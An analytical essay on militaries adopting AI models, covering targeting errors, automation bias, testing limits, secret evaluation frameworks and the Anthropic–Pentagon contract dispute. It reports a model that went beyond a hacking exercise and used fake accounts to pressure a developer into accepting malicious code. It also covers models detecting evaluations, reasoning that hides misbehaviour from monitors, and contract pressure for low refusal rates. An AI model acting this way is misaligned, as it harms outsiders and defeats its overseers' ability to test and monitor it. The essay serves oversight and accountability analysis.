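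The deadliest disputed case is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 175 people, most of them children. The school stood next to an Iranian military compound. ProPublica reported that, within days of the strike, open-source investigators had found video showing that a US-made Tomahawk missile was probably responsible. The New York Times then reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found the US responsible, and that the strike resulted from a targeting mistake.

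The mistake was probably the use of an old record. According to Military Times, people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, Common Dreams reported. Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. It also interviewed Ukrainian drone operators who thought they recognised the cause, but the one who described how such a failure could happen had no inside knowledge of the strike.

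In September three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general be given unrestricted access to investigate Minab and the Chinese ship. Their letter cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated data at Minab. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish this.

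No public evidence shows that a model chose the school. Outdated records have misled military planners even when AI was not used. Software could have made the problem worse by showing an old record on a map that looked current, or it could have had no part in the strike. A model comparing the record with recent images might have detected the school. An investigation would need to establish where the coordinates came from, who last checked them and what the approving officer saw.

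The Pentagon had weakened one of the offices meant to prevent such mistakes. An inspector general's report, described by The Intercept (2026), found that parts of the department had stopped funding a data platform for civilian-harm work and had lost or reassigned many of the staff responsible for it. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran, but thought it could have made a difference, including by starting inquiries immediately.

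### Why people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias is one reason why a person in the chain may not catch an error. It can make people follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a danger because the machine did not flag it. It can come from laziness, but also from experience with a reliable system. If a system has been right the last 50 times, checking the next answer feels like a waste of effort, especially to a busy officer.

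Military crews acted on mistaken computer classifications before language models existed. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the classification and shot down the jet, killing both airmen aboard.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, some received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers measured how often participants did so and compared this with how much they knew about AI.

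People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task also affected people's choices.

If the result carries over to armed forces, a short introduction to AI could be worse than none, because it may remove beginners' suspicion without teaching them when the system fails. That would matter for a department giving AI models to three million people. But the participants were members of the public looking at aircraft, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained officers might be more careful, or the pressure of a real war might make them defer more. The experiment also did not test long written reports, where errors are harder to see than in a picture.

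Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that a targeting officer in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. He described agreeing with the software as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Others may have examined the targets before they reached him, but 45 seconds is too short for him to go back through the original intelligence.

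### The case for using AI anyway

The military has good reasons to want these systems. Its sensors collect far more data than people can review, and people can die if nobody looks at an image that shows a missile launcher, or families moving into a building on the target list. Tired analysts also misread documents. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, argues that the department has used too little AI in the past (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). Officials quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* say the United States must not fall behind if it may one day have to fight China.

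Adversaries are already using the same tools. According to Schuler, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted an Iran-linked user who used Claude to build software to track US naval positions from public information. The resulting material included ship and aircraft identifiers and searches for commercial satellite images. A navy that analyses such data more slowly than its opponent could lose ships.

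The evidence that AI saves labour is fairly strong. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This hundredfold difference is hard to dismiss, although Maven may not account for all of it, because other technology also improved over those two decades.

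The evidence that AI reduces error is much weaker. Manson reported in 2024 that humans identified tanks with 84% accuracy, compared with about 60% for Maven, which did worse in snow. These figures describe older image-recognition software and should not be applied to the far more capable models of late 2026. But they show that a system can greatly increase the number of targets while being less accurate than the people it assists.

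A fair test would compare similar targets with and without AI, and count both the civilians each method put at risk and the real threats it missed. The Pentagon has not published such a comparison. It would struggle to make one for past strikes if, as its spokesperson said, US forces cannot tell whether they used AI in a specific strike.

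## Why these systems are hard to check

There is no published comparison of errors, and it is hard to judge a targeting model's reliability by inspecting the model itself. Nobody can read its inner workings as a set of rules, the company that built it keeps much of what it knows about the model private, and the government classifies how the military uses it.

### What the weights don't reveal

When an officer asks a language model what a warehouse contains, the software converts the question and any attached documents into lists of numbers. It combines these with the model's weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. In older software, an engineer could find the line of code that labels any vehicle with a launch rail a missile launcher, but a language model has no such line. Billions of weights each contribute a little to its answer, and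 many of them also affect answers on unrelated subjects such as cooking or tax law.

Researchers can find some patterns inside models that correspond to ideas, and can sometimes change a model's answers by strengthening or weakening those patterns. But they can't yet trace a long answer, or even a label such as "probable launcher", back to all its causes.

An army could instead check the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. An officer could review this text like a junior analyst's memo if it reliably showed how the model reached its conclusion, but an incident in July 2026 is good evidence that it doesn't always do so.

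The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model went beyond the exercise and attacked real people unconnected to it. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

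Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulated copies to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated characters. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

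This result shows that a military buyer cannot find out how a model will act by interviewing it. A model could answer every question about the laws of war correctly and still recommend a strike that it would have called unlawful if asked. The result came from an agent breaking into computers, however, so it does not measure how often a model misreads a cargo manifest. Reading the model's reasoning while it works is only a partial remedy. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when that reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

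Anthropic had the weights, the training data and its own records, but it still could not identify a single root cause of the behaviour when it assessed the incidents. It found that this kind of biased reasoning had decreased in its models over time and thinks that newer training is responsible. It also admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". (Misalignment is when a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.) A defence ministry with less access has little reason to expect its own audit to do better.

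Tests also cover very few of the situations in which a model may be used in war. Suppose ten features describe a situation, such as the weather, the type of sensor and the language of the intercepted calls, and each can take five values. There are then nearly ten million possible combinations, and a thorough set of 10,000 tests would cover about one in a thousand. A good model can generalise from the combinations it was trained on to others, but the buyer wants to know whether it will do so correctly in an unfamiliar war.

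Sometimes the tests are too easy to show the limits of what a model can do. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR concluded from other evidence that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend. It is harder for a buyer to confirm that a model is unable to do something, such as break out of a restricted network, than to confirm that it can translate Persian.

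### When a model suspects a test

Even a large and difficult set of tests is useful only if the model behaves the same way in real use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being evaluated in 96% of cases in one of the institute's tests.

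That number doesn't show that the model behaved differently, because a model may consider the possibility without believing it, or believe it and behave the same way. There is also no figure for how often Mythos 5.2 has the same thought during real work. If that figure were also around 96%, the thought would not distinguish tests from real work, and the test results might carry over well. If it were 5%, nearly every test would have put the model in a state it seldom enters during real work.

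Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers tested them on similar situations, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested, XenoSpectrum reports. Either would produce the same good score, so running the same test again would not settle the question.

Test awareness mostly undermines a military buyer's tests of conduct, such as whether an agent stays within its orders. It matters less for tests of ordinary competence, because a model that doesn't know an Arabic word will get it wrong whether or not it suspects a test. A model that hides what it can do would be an exception. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models have stronger covert capabilities, or notice evaluations more often, than it believes.

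A model may also mistake a real situation for a simulated one, and armed forces are unusually exposed to this danger. Mythos 5 caused harm in July while reasoning that real people were simulated. Militaries constantly run exercises with invented enemies and realistic reports, so what a model sees in a real crisis may look much like a drill. A model that mistakes the crisis for a drill could recommend actions it would not recommend if it believed the situation was real.

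### What developers keep private

Developers that keep their weights private also seldom fully describe their training data. They have reasonable motives, since a rival could copy their methods and a hostile state that stole the weights could run the model without restrictions. But a buyer can't check whether a model learned about Iranian launchers from a current manual or a thirty-year-old one. Open-weight models only partly solve this, since most of their developers publish the weights without the data.

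Companies also hold findings about their models' behaviour that outsiders rarely see. An exception came in October 2026, when Anthropic let METR read the internal version of its August risk report, which contained material missing from the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines the company's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

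Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

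The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process. The company deserves some credit for letting an outsider publish such criticism.

A defence ministry that read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of Anthropic's monitoring, and it has no way of knowing whether the same is true of other vendors. An assurance that depends on a model's limits also no longer holds once a more capable model is released. METR's assessment doesn't show whether a model is reliable enough for targeting, because it covered the chance of a catastrophe caused by misalignment. A model could be safe in that sense and still confuse two warehouses when identifying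 targets.

METR got much more access for its next assessment, which dealt with AI's role in speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying assessment of research acceleration, METR disclosed that Anthropic had this time used its right to redact. The company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers cannot use that evidence to check METR's conclusion.

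Developers can also reduce outside testers' access to their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in the British government. The 96% figure exists because AISI did get an early version of the next model, Mythos 5.2. If Anthropic had refused again, the public might not have learned of that result.

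### The White House's unpublished framework

Governments can demand more from developers than METR can, but they may keep the results to themselves. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a framework, within 60 days, under which AI companies could submit frontier models to the government before release. On 4 August, White House staff reviewed the resulting framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The White House did not plan to publish it, and three people familiar with the talks said that only participating companies would get the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

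Some of the contents leaked the same day. According to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It excludes open models. The government would get a model for up to 30 days before release, hold it in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and keep detailed logs. The executive order classifies the process for benchmarking cyber capabilities. Participation is voluntary, and under the order the framework can't be read as a licensing requirement.

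Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A company can decline to take part, and if it does take part, the public can't find out which tests it passed.

Five Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, had complained about secrecy just before the meeting. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) is dated 3 August, a day before the news that the framework would stay private, so their complaint was broader than that decision. In June the administration had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. The senators accepted that it may have had real security concerns, but warned of harm when standards are "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", according to CyberScoop. They also argued that an administration using powers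 delegated by Congress must keep Congress informed. They wanted a public framework set out in law and a reply within 30 days, MeriTalk reports.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, a coalition of advocates urged the president to publish the White House's AI framework. Nearly a month later, the framework was still secret and two Democratic senators were asking how much the industry had influenced it, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

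Semafor's *Reed's view* compares secret government tests of AI models unfavourably with drug and car safety, where nobody would accept secrecy, but concludes that the government probably has little to hide yet because the science of testing these models is so young. That is plausible, but it isn't much comfort to a military buyer, because the tests would mainly concern whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. A model could pass them all and still be bad at reading radar tracks. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), the administration was considering in the spring whether to require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments use them, which would be closer to what a military buyer needs.

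The Commerce Department's small centre for assessing new AI models is a civilian office that might have published results, but it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its staff have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, which raises doubts about the centre's independence.

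Secrecy about military use goes further, and some of it is justified. An enemy who learned that a system performs badly in snow would move its launchers when it snowed. That is a good reason to withhold test results from the public, but not from inspectors and legislators with security clearances, such as the lawmakers who asked about the school in Minab.

Suppose a model labels a warehouse "probable launcher", and the strike kills a family. The military has the prompt and the documents, but not the training data or the developer's record of similar mistakes. The developer has those, but only its staff with clearance could see the prompt. An outside researcher who might recognise the fault from other models has access to neither the military's evidence nor the developer's. Even if all three cooperated, they would still have to explain an answer computed from billions of unlabelled numbers.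 Classification, the developer's control of its data and the difficulty of interpreting the model can together leave nobody able to investigate, though any one of them alone would leave someone who could.

### Can testing replace explanation?

One view is that an army needs to know how often a model is wrong and can leave the reasons to scientists. Commanders have always relied on things they could not explain. Generals depend on colonels whose brains they cannot inspect, and few soldiers could say how a radar works. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because they could see that it did.

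Excluding AI systems because they are opaque would rule out too much. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* recounts that appeal judges hearing Anthropic's case against the Pentagon asked whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's systems justified treating the company as a national security risk. If it did, the same reasoning would exclude OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models are no easier to interpret.

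Statistics put a price on the argument. If a system fails with probability p on each case, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough passes to push that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

Showing that a model fails less than once in 100 cases takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000. Even the lower rate would mean up to five errors a day at Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day.

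For some military work, an army can check a model by testing it. It can collect 3,000 recordings whose correct translations it knows, run the model on them overnight, and compare its errors with those of human translators on the same recordings. It can also test predictions of when an aircraft part will wear out against when the part actually does. Testing works here because the tasks are stable, they recur constantly, and someone finds out the right answer. The army can repeat the whole set of tests when a new version of the model arrives. It can also ask a model the same question a thousand times with a single detail changed, which would be impractical with a person. Requiring an explanation of how the model reaches its answers in these cases would keep a useful tool from people who need it.

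The calculation assumes, however, that the tests resemble real cases, and there are few real crises to model them on. Nuclear-armed states have confronted each other directly only a handful of times, as over Cuba in 1962 and Kargil in 1999. Nobody can assemble 3,000 such crises with known right answers. Even the few real ones are hard to score, because historians still argue about what the leaders should have done. War games can supply more scenarios, but their designers decide what counts as a good outcome.

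Random testing can understate how often a system will fail in war, because an enemy can cause failures deliberately. A flaw that appears once in 1,000 random test cases looks minor. But if an opponent discovers that a certain pattern of netting makes the software mistake launchers for farm equipment, it will put that netting on every launcher, and the failure rate for launchers will approach 100%. Testers can hire people to look for such tricks, but they won't know how many remain undiscovered.

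Frequent model updates leave little time for some checks. Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of public release. That is plenty of time to repeat the translation test, but probably too little to run exercises with real staff or watch an agent work through tasks that last weeks. Anthropic had a similar problem with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards. The institute recommends releasing models in stages and authorising them repeatedly, with close monitoring throughout.

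Errors by language models are harder to trace and correct than those of human staffs or older weapons. A commander can question a colonel, and armies have centuries of experience with the mistakes that tired or frightened officers make. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the official inquiry found that the system's criteria for classifying something as an enemy missile were too broad, a design fault that engineers can fix by narrowing the criteria. When a language model makes an error, engineers can retrain it and test it again, but they cannot be sure that they have removed the cause.

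Close monitoring during use would catch some of what the tests miss, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). If that continues, armed forces will have to rely more on checks that don't involve the model, such as having someone review the original intelligence, as officials did when they stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship.

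## Who decides what a military model may do: the firm or the state

The company that built a military model can act as a check on it, in addition to testing and human review. A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, or sell it on the condition that the buyer not use it for certain purposes. In early 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its systems after the company insisted on two such conditions. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

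### What each side can do to the other

Ordinary customers use a model over the internet, and it runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can watch for misuse, change the model overnight or close an account. The developer loses most of these options when the model runs on a classified network. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the clearest public account of which options remain. It describes Claude Gov, the version of Claude that Anthropic made for national security agencies.

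| Vendor's means | Ordinary customer | Claude Gov on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Training new versions | The developer replaces the model when it likes | Still works, but the military and its cloud providers test each version before they accept it |
| Refusals trained into the weights | The model declines some requests | Still work, but the developer cannot adjust them after delivery |
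| Filters and monitoring | Can block harmful use as it happens | The monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and blocks nothing |
| Usage terms | The developer can look for breaches | A promise on paper, because Anthropic cannot see the prompts |
| Remote updates | Possible at any time | Impossible, since a whole new model has to replace the old one |
| Withdrawal of service | The developer closes the account | The developer cannot switch off a delivered model, but can decline to supply the next |

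Anthropic cannot switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. Its technical influence is limited to what it trains into the model before delivery. The maker of an open-weight model has even less influence, because an army that holds the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

The state can write its demands into contracts, buy from someone else, or formally exclude a supplier. It also has compulsory powers. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president make companies put government orders first, though it is unclear whether it could force a developer to supply a model without its usual limits. Export controls can take a product off the market. In February 2026 the Trump administration punished Anthropic for refusing to remove some safeguards, but in June it imposed export controls on the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after someone found a way around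 the models' safeguards, and Anthropic shut off access to both. According to Techdirt, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had warned the government. The administration lifted the controls once Anthropic had added safeguards, as Crilly (2026) reported in *Security expert*.

### The two limits

Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a model could combine records that an agency lawfully holds on millions of people into a profile of each one. He objected to autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude could not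 yet do it reliably.

The two limits did not trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted an any-lawful-use term, which lets the military use a model for any legal purpose without further limits from the vendor. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to include the term in every contract for AI services.

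A contract term that permits any lawful use lets the government's own lawyers decide what a model may do. The term sounds modest, since no company should want an army to break the law, but US law does not ban autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon directive that requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and a defence secretary can rewrite a directive.

In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If the Pentagon and Anthropic both meant what they said, they nearly agreed on how the military should use Claude. They disagreed on whether a company should be able to hold the government to those limits.

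Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

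Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments like Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

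### OpenAI takes the contract

Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work and accepted their use for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and letting its models direct autonomous weapons on their own, largely through references to existing laws and Pentagon policies. It also planned to run its own safety software around the models. After public criticism, the two sides added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

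In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer. Software that can block a request may restrain an army more than a contract clause does when the company that wrote the clause cannot see what the army is doing. But the software's value depends on which requests it blocks, and the public cannot check that.

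OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that military decisions were not theirs to make. Some might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, he said, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt.

On 2 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, wrote the memo that called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two different laws the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued on 9 March, challenging one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington.

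### Two laws and two rulings

The first law dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign suppliers might plant flaws in military computers. It defines supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who might do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The two courts disagreed largely because of these small differences in wording.

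In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August 2026. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic showed that it could not access a deployed model, and the government backed away from the claim. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic because the company had been hostile in the press. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and broken the 2010 law. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

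By then, the government's lawyers had largely backed away from Hegseth's post. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that the designation under the 2010 law did not stop contractors from using Claude on other work, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

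In April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the second designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, sets out how Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, defined "manipulate" and "deny". He gave "manipulate" its neutral dictionary meaning, to skilfully arrange, operate or control something, and read "deny" as declining to grant or allow. On this reading, a company that trains a model not to perform a task manipulates the model to deny a function,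 whatever its motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch. The court's majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority described the technology correctly. An army could keep using a version it trusts, but it would fall behind armies that upgrade. Testing each new version would not fully protect it either, since even developers cannot find everything their training has put into a model.

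Every vendor trains its own new versions, so any of them could sabotage a model. Anthropic differed from the others by announcing what it would not allow, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Under her reading, a contractor that openly enforces a restriction is not manipulating anything. She warned that the majority's reading would force whichever company replaced Anthropic to give the secretary what he asked for or "risk being designated a national security threat".

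Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Henderson's reading seems better. Under the majority's definitions, a software firm whose licence caps the number of users has arranged its product to decline a function. The secretary would still have to find a national security risk before excluding the firm, but the definitions themselves would rule out very little.

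The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower 2010 law, but they disagreed with her about the government's motive. Lin thought the government was punishing criticism, while Katsas thought it was reacting to the rejection of a contract term it considered essential. The Pentagon had asked for the term months before the public dispute, which supports Katsas. But a contractual disagreement does not explain why a company making army boots must stop buying Claude for its accounts department, and Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" also supports Lin's view.

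On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among the request's supporters.

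The request was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

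### "Minimal refusal rates"

Contract records that The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit show that the Pentagon also wanted to influence what a model will refuse to do. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, labelled P00003, calls for a special model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version numbered P00003.

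OpenAI says it never agreed to the clause. It says that The Intercept received an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. That may be true, but The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. The records are good evidence that the Pentagon asked for such a model, but they do not establish that OpenAI supplied one.

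A state may have good reasons to ask a firm for a model that refuses fewer questions. Models trained for the public often decline questions about explosives or viruses, even though soldiers and doctors can have legitimate reasons to ask them. An army bomb-disposal unit, for example, needs a model that will discuss bombs. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

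A refusal rate is a poor measure to put in a contract because it counts mistaken and justified refusals together. If a model receives 10,000 requests and refuses 95 legitimate ones and five that seek help with something unlawful, its refusal rate is 1%. Fixing only the mistakes lowers the rate to 0.05%. Getting to zero requires the model to help with the five unlawful requests too, and a clause that asks for the lowest possible rate encourages this. A better clause would limit only refusals of lawful requests. Most of the released contract is redacted, so it may have included such a qualification.

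### Starlink and Microsoft

Other technology companies have limited what armies do with their products. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, became essential to Ukrainian military communications soon after Russia invaded in February 2022. That September, Ukraine wanted coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea so that it could attack the Russian fleet with sea drones. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched off the coverage during the attack, but later corrected this to say that it had never been on there.

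In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious allegation, that Musk had ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson, during a 2022 counteroffensive. Its sources said Ukrainian troops lost communications and contact with some drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The company had said publicly in early 2023 that it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink.

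Musk may have been right to fear a wider war, but nobody had elected him to make that judgement for Ukraine, and the soldiers who relied on Starlink had no say in it. He also had more leverage than Anthropic, because SpaceX operates Starlink and can turn it off by area, whereas a model on a classified network keeps running even if its maker objects.

Microsoft's case is a more favourable example of a firm limiting military use of its technology. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated and found evidence that supported parts of the report. In September it cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry,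 but continued its other work for the Israeli military.

Microsoft could enforce its terms because the data sat in its own data centres and the customer was a foreign military that could not designate the company a security risk. Even so, it acted only after journalists had made the surveillance public. The company said it had reviewed its business records but not the customer's content, out of respect for privacy. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere soon after the first story and planned to use Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

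### The case for the state

Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. People who like Anthropic's two limits might think differently about company limits if another supplier refused to let its model help defend Taiwan because the supplier's owner had factories in China. A rule that lets companies choose which lawful operations to support would protect both refusals.

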